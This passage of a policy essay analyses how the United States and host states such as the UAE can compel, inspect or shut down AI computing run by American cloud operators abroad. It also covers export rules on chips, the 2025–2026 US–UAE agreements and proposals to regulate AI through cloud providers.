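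The government needs a warrant to get the weights, and its right to them depends on the untested reading of the 1986 Act. The parent's ownership and its engineers' access would satisfy either American test of control. A model with a trillion parameters stored at eight bits each takes up about a terabyte, which could be copied over a 10-gigabit connection in under 15 minutes. If the Indian developer encrypted its saved copies with its own key, the company could hand over only unreadable files. The company could not use the CLOUD Act's special motion to object, because neither India nor the UAE has an executive agreement with the United States.

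No general federal rule appears to require cloud operators to report large runs, and President Trump revoked the order that had called for such reports. Reporting would be technically simple. The operator could do it without reading any of the customer's data, since the number of chips multiplied by the hours they ran gives an upper limit on the size of a run. At 40% of their top speed for 16-bit numbers, these 20,000 chips would take about two weeks to perform 10^25 operations, the threshold at which the EU's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission of a general-purpose model. That duty applies to developers that offer their models in the EU, wherever they train them, so it would bind the company in Bengaluru if it wanted European customers, but it would not bind the operator in Abu Dhabi.

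The U.S. government has considerable power to end the service, but that power depends on who the customer is. If the developer's ultimate parent were Chinese, the November 2026 rule would require a license, because 20,000 H100 chips have about 26 times the computing power at which the requirement begins. If the Treasury put the developer on a sanctions list, the operator's American parent could not serve it. Most American sanctions do not directly bind a foreign subsidiary, but the Seattle engineers could not help the subsidiary serve a listed customer. The subsidiary may be unable to run the site without them.

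An Indian company that is neither Chinese-owned nor under sanctions is harder to cut off. The Commerce Department could send the operator an is-informed letter, as it did to Anthropic. But the statute covers exports and changes in an item's use or user, and nothing has changed if the customer has rented the same chips from the start. The operator would have a reasonable case in court, though it might not want to risk penalties by continuing the service during the case.

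Carrying out the order would take minutes. The engineers would cancel the developer's credentials, and the software that assigns work to the chips would stop the developer's jobs. The developer would lose the work done since it last saved a copy of the weights. If it kept copies elsewhere, it could resume training on another company's chips, so the shutdown would only delay the run.

American power over the company helps least with inspection. American officials need the UAE's consent to use their powers inside an Emirati building, even if the operator invites them. The United States could instead require the parent company to show its logs in Seattle or send its own auditors. It can also seek companies' agreement in advance. In 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security began offering easier access to chips for foreign data centers that accept certain security measures. The program is part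 of an older scheme in which approved companies agree to visits by American officials. A company that later refused a visit could lose its access to chips, but officials still could not enter by force.

The last order would arise if an Emirati court told the subsidiary to keep serving the customer after the US government had told the parent to stop. No American statute gives officials a general power to make a company break its host state's law. American courts reach that result indirectly, by enforcing their own orders and leaving the company to face the consequences abroad, as they did with the Bank of Nova Scotia.

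Congress has legislated more directly on foreign boycotts. The antiboycott law bars American companies, and foreign subsidiaries they control, from joining foreign boycotts that the United States does not support. Its main target was the Arab League's boycott of Israel, in which the UAE took part until 2020. The law still lets companies based in a foreign country follow some of that country's laws, because Congress recognized that staff there cannot simply ignore them. A US order to defy the host country is most likely to work if the company can obey it from the United States before the host reacts, and least likely if local employees would have to carry it out and risk arrest.

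### Changing the owner, the operator or the location

If an Emirati fund bought 60% of the subsidiary, the Seattle company could no longer direct the subsidiary's board, and its legal right to the data would be weaker. But if the company still ran the machines under a management contract, the United States could order it to disclose whatever data its engineers could obtain, or to withdraw the engineers.

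If a fund bought 60% of the Seattle company itself, the purchase would matter even less to a judge, because the company would still be American, with American staff and property. It might lose privileges that export rules give to companies whose ultimate parent is American, but it would still be subject to American orders.

Replacing the operator matters far more, because if an independent Emirati company owned and ran the chips, nobody in Seattle could name the customer, copy the weights or stop the work. The United States would have only its export rules on the chips and its influence over the UAE. But an independent operator may still rely on American software. Stanford HAI, a university AI research institute, reviewed the "sovereign" products of Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI and found that they often leave customers dependent in different ways. A local operator that needs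 an American supplier to install or update its management software is only partly independent.

Putting the chips on a ship would mainly weaken the host state's control over them. On the high seas, a ship is normally under the sole jurisdiction of the state whose flag it flies, and a satellite remains under the jurisdiction of the state that registered it. If the Seattle company ran its chips on a Panamanian ship, its engineers could still obey an American order, and the company would no longer need to worry about Emirati police. Panama would have jurisdiction but few means of enforcing it in mid-ocean. The ship would need fuel for roughly 30 megawatts of continuous power and would have to visit ports, where the coastal state could detain it. Satellites are much further from operating at this scale, as the American company Starcloud launched a single H100 in November 2025.

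Direct orders fail against a company with no assets, staff or customers in the state that issues them. If a Kazakh company ran the 20,000 chips in Kazakhstan for a Kazakh customer, an American court would struggle to establish personal jurisdiction, and the company could ignore any fine. The United States could still blacklist the company, threaten its suppliers and banks, or stop it from buying replacement chips. Blocking replacements is a serious threat because Richardson and colleagues found American-designed chips in every AI project whose chips they could identify. But it works slowly, and the chips already in Kazakhstan would keep running. To stop them, the United States would have to persuade the Kazakh government.

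A home state's power over computing run abroad changes decisively once no one in that state can command the machines or the people running them. Bringing in a new shareholder, setting up a foreign subsidiary or putting the machines on a ship does not by itself remove that control.

### What the host state can do

Without American consent, the Emirati government could enter the data center, seize the servers, detain the managers and order the local grid company to cut the power. At about $30,000 each, 20,000 H100s are worth around $600 million, so the parent company would take even a credible threat of seizure seriously.

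Seizure would give the UAE the hardware but not necessarily the service. The chips can do any kind of AI work, and skilled engineers could erase the machines and install new software, but this would take time, and the customer's files might be encrypted or stored elsewhere. The UAE would also have trouble getting repairs and replacements from American suppliers. A state that seized an American data center would have difficulty attracting others.

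Cutting off electricity is a quicker way to stop a run, and the operator cannot easily avoid it by moving. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) points out that computing cannot move freely because it depends on power, cooling, network connections and proximity to users. An operator can copy weights to another country in minutes but may wait years for a site with enough electricity to use them.

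Host states also influence computing through ordinary regulation, which they use more often than drastic measures. Richardson and colleagues found reports of serious setbacks, such as delays and cancellations, in 12% of the projects they studied. The most commonly reported causes were politics and regulation in the host country, or shortages of money, energy, skilled staff or chips. The rate was 30% in Malaysia, 27% in Ireland and 25% in the Netherlands, where environmental rules repeatedly held up planning. Permits give governments the most control before construction. Once the chips are running, a government that wants to stop one customer's work has to rely on the operator's cooperation or shut down part of the site, which may also affect hospitals and banks.

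The home state and the host state can therefore each stop the computing, the home state by giving orders to the operator and the host state by closing the building or cutting its power. Neither can easily keep it running without the other's cooperation. If Washington orders the Seattle engineers to shut the customer out, the UAE can punish them but may not be able to restore the service. An American court likewise cannot restore the power if the UAE cuts it off. Governments that want a service to continue have a reason to agree on its terms before anybody builds it.

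### Terms of the Gulf agreements

In May 2025 the United States and the UAE announced a planned five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The Arab Times reported that G42, a state-backed Emirati technology company, would develthe campus and American companies would operate its data centers. It also cited a Reuters report that the UAE might import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. The UAE promised to bring its national security rules closer to American ones and to prevent American technology from being diverted.

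The United States and the UAE would jointly regulate access to the computing power and reserve it for American technology companies and approved cloud providers (TechRepublic's *US and UAE Team Up for World's Largest AI Campus* (2025)). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick extended the idea beyond the Gulf, writing that advanced data centers abroad would be authorized only if they used operators and cloud providers approved by the US government (The National, 2025). The choice of operator was thus a term of the deal. Through an American operator, the US government can find out who the customers are and cut them off without sending officials to the UAE.

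The two governments have not published most of the details. When the Commerce Department later approved chip sales to G42 and to the Saudi company Humain, it imposed "rigorous security and reporting requirements" on both. The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, urged the department to publish these requirements so that other companies could plan for them. Without the text, outsiders cannot tell whether "reporting" means listing customers, describing training runs or only confirming that the chips have not been moved.

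By May 2026 the UAE had received its first Nvidia chips under the partnership, and its government expected the first 500 megawatts of the campus to open that year (UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*). On July 10 the United States relaxed its rules further. The measure, which appeared in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), divides buyers in the UAE into four groups:

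| Buyer in the UAE | License for advanced AI chips |
|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Not needed |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | Not needed |
| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | Not needed until April 6, 2027 |
| Everyone else, including other state-owned companies | Needed, unless the Commerce Department adds the company to the list |

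Under an unusual deadline, the two Emirati companies must become U.S.-headquartered by April 6, 2027, to keep their approval, or else apply again, according to Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE*. The United States is using its control over chips to bring independent operators under its direct authority. If G42 moved its headquarters, Washington could give it the same orders it can give the Seattle company, even if G42's owners and most of its staff stayed in Abu Dhabi.

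The July rule also weakened American control in one respect. The government can easily attach conditions to a license, and the approved buyers no longer need one. The published rule does not require them to report training runs or admit inspectors. Under the rule, they remain subject to export rules based on an item's use or user, including the November limit on Chinese-owned customers. Microsoft's subsidiary in Abu Dhabi therefore still needs a license before it gives a Chinese-owned customer a significant amount of computing power. The Commerce Department also keeps an export control officer in the UAE who works with the local authorities.

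Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) say in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* that it is unclear what the United States got in return for the July concessions. The rule cites the UAE's help against Iran, its controls on sensitive trade and its investments in the United States, which the rule values at over $1 trillion. Freifeld (2026) also mentions new revenue for American technology companies in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*. None of these benefits helps officials find out what AI models people are training in Abu Dhabi.

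*U.S. AI Statecraft*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes the Emirati and Saudi partnerships as possible models for other countries. It also warns that without effective governance and lasting American leverage, they could be American-led "in name only". The license-free chips for Emirati government agencies are the clearest example of that risk, because an agency that runs its own machines has no American operator that Washington could order to stop.

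### Regulating AI through cloud operators

Some researchers want governments to regularly use this power over operators. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Lennart Heim and colleagues, proposed that cloud companies act as intermediaries between governments and AI developers. In Richardson and colleagues' summary, operators would keep records, check developers' commitments about their use of computing power, and enforce rules. For instance, a cloud company might confirm the identity of any customer that rents more than a set number of chips, report unusually large computing jobs, and suspend a developer that a regulator had found in breach of the law.

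The proposal has practical advantages. A regulator would deal with a few large companies, which already record chips and hours for billing. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all their computing power from cloud providers, so a few companies' records would cover much of the most advanced work. Operators can also act on chips already running abroad, whereas an export ban mainly affects future deliveries. Richardson and colleagues think control through operators may be the United States' second most far-reaching tool for influencing AI abroad, after controls on chips. They expect it to become more important if other countries learn to do without American chips.

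Cloud companies are less useful as a check on developers that own their data centers. When Google or Meta trains a model on its own chips, the operator and the developer are the same company, and no outsider keeps the records. A regulator can still give that company orders, but it would have to rely on what the company reports about itself. Even an independent operator can't tell from the number of chips in use whether a large run is for medical research or for weapons. A cloud company that has invested in its customer also has a reason not to look closely.

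Strict rules could lead an operator to move its headquarters to a friendlier country, or customers to switch to operators that were never American. Moving would be very costly for Amazon or Microsoft, whose managers, engineers, investors and largest data centers are in the United States. Registering abroad would not help much while those people and assets stayed. American export rules can also continue to apply despite some corporate changes. In September 2025 the Commerce Department extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to businesses that those companies own by half or more. Morgan Lewis (2025) interprets this as a warning that companies should not expect to escape the restrictions by reorganizing or artificially diluting ownership. But the government then suspended the rule for a year, until November 9, 2026 (Federal Register, 2025), which has weakened the warning in practice.

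Customers can move out of a government's reach more easily than operators can. Richardson and colleagues found more than $10 billion of projects with no identifiable American or Chinese operator in countries such as India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa. If American operators had to report every large run, even a developer with nothing to hide might prefer a local competitor that kept its plans private. Controls on chips limit this for now, since the competitor probably needs American hardware. The two kinds of control therefore support each other, and a rule that covered only operators would become less effective as other sources of chips improved.

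Operators would also face more conflicting orders. If the United States can make a cloud company report an Indian customer's training run in Abu Dhabi, India and the UAE can demand that the company keep the run secret. Disputes over evidence usually concern a few accounts, but a standing duty to report would create the same conflict for every large customer. Richardson and colleagues expect the United States to have to negotiate such claims with host countries. The American and British agreement on production orders is a partial model. States could agree in advance which runs an operator must report and to whom, and promise not to punish it for reporting them. Agreement on shutdowns would be harder to reach, because few governments would let another state decide when their ministries lose a service.

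The most serious objection is that the system would give a few states power over everyone else. Kenya's government has no large AI cloud company to give orders to, although foreign companies may hold its citizens' data and run its public services. According to the World Bank, high-income countries had 77% of the world's shared data center capacity in June 2025, and low-income countries had less than 0.1%. Most states could not respond to an American order with a comparable one. They would depend on American rules in which their voters have no say, and the June 2026 order affected their citizens without consultation.

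Supporters of regulation through operators can reply that this inequality already exists. Without an agreed system, the United States can still use sanctions and is-informed letters, which are less predictable than a published rule with a right of appeal. That is a good argument for limiting American power, but a weaker one for adding new duties to it. Smaller states can protect themselves to some extent by making a right to notice, or a minimum period of continued service, a condition of the permit and the electricity contract. They can also buy from operators in more than one country, so no single government can cut off everything. A host with cheap electricity and several companies competing to build there can insist on such terms, while a country that needs its first data center may have to accept whatever the operator offers.
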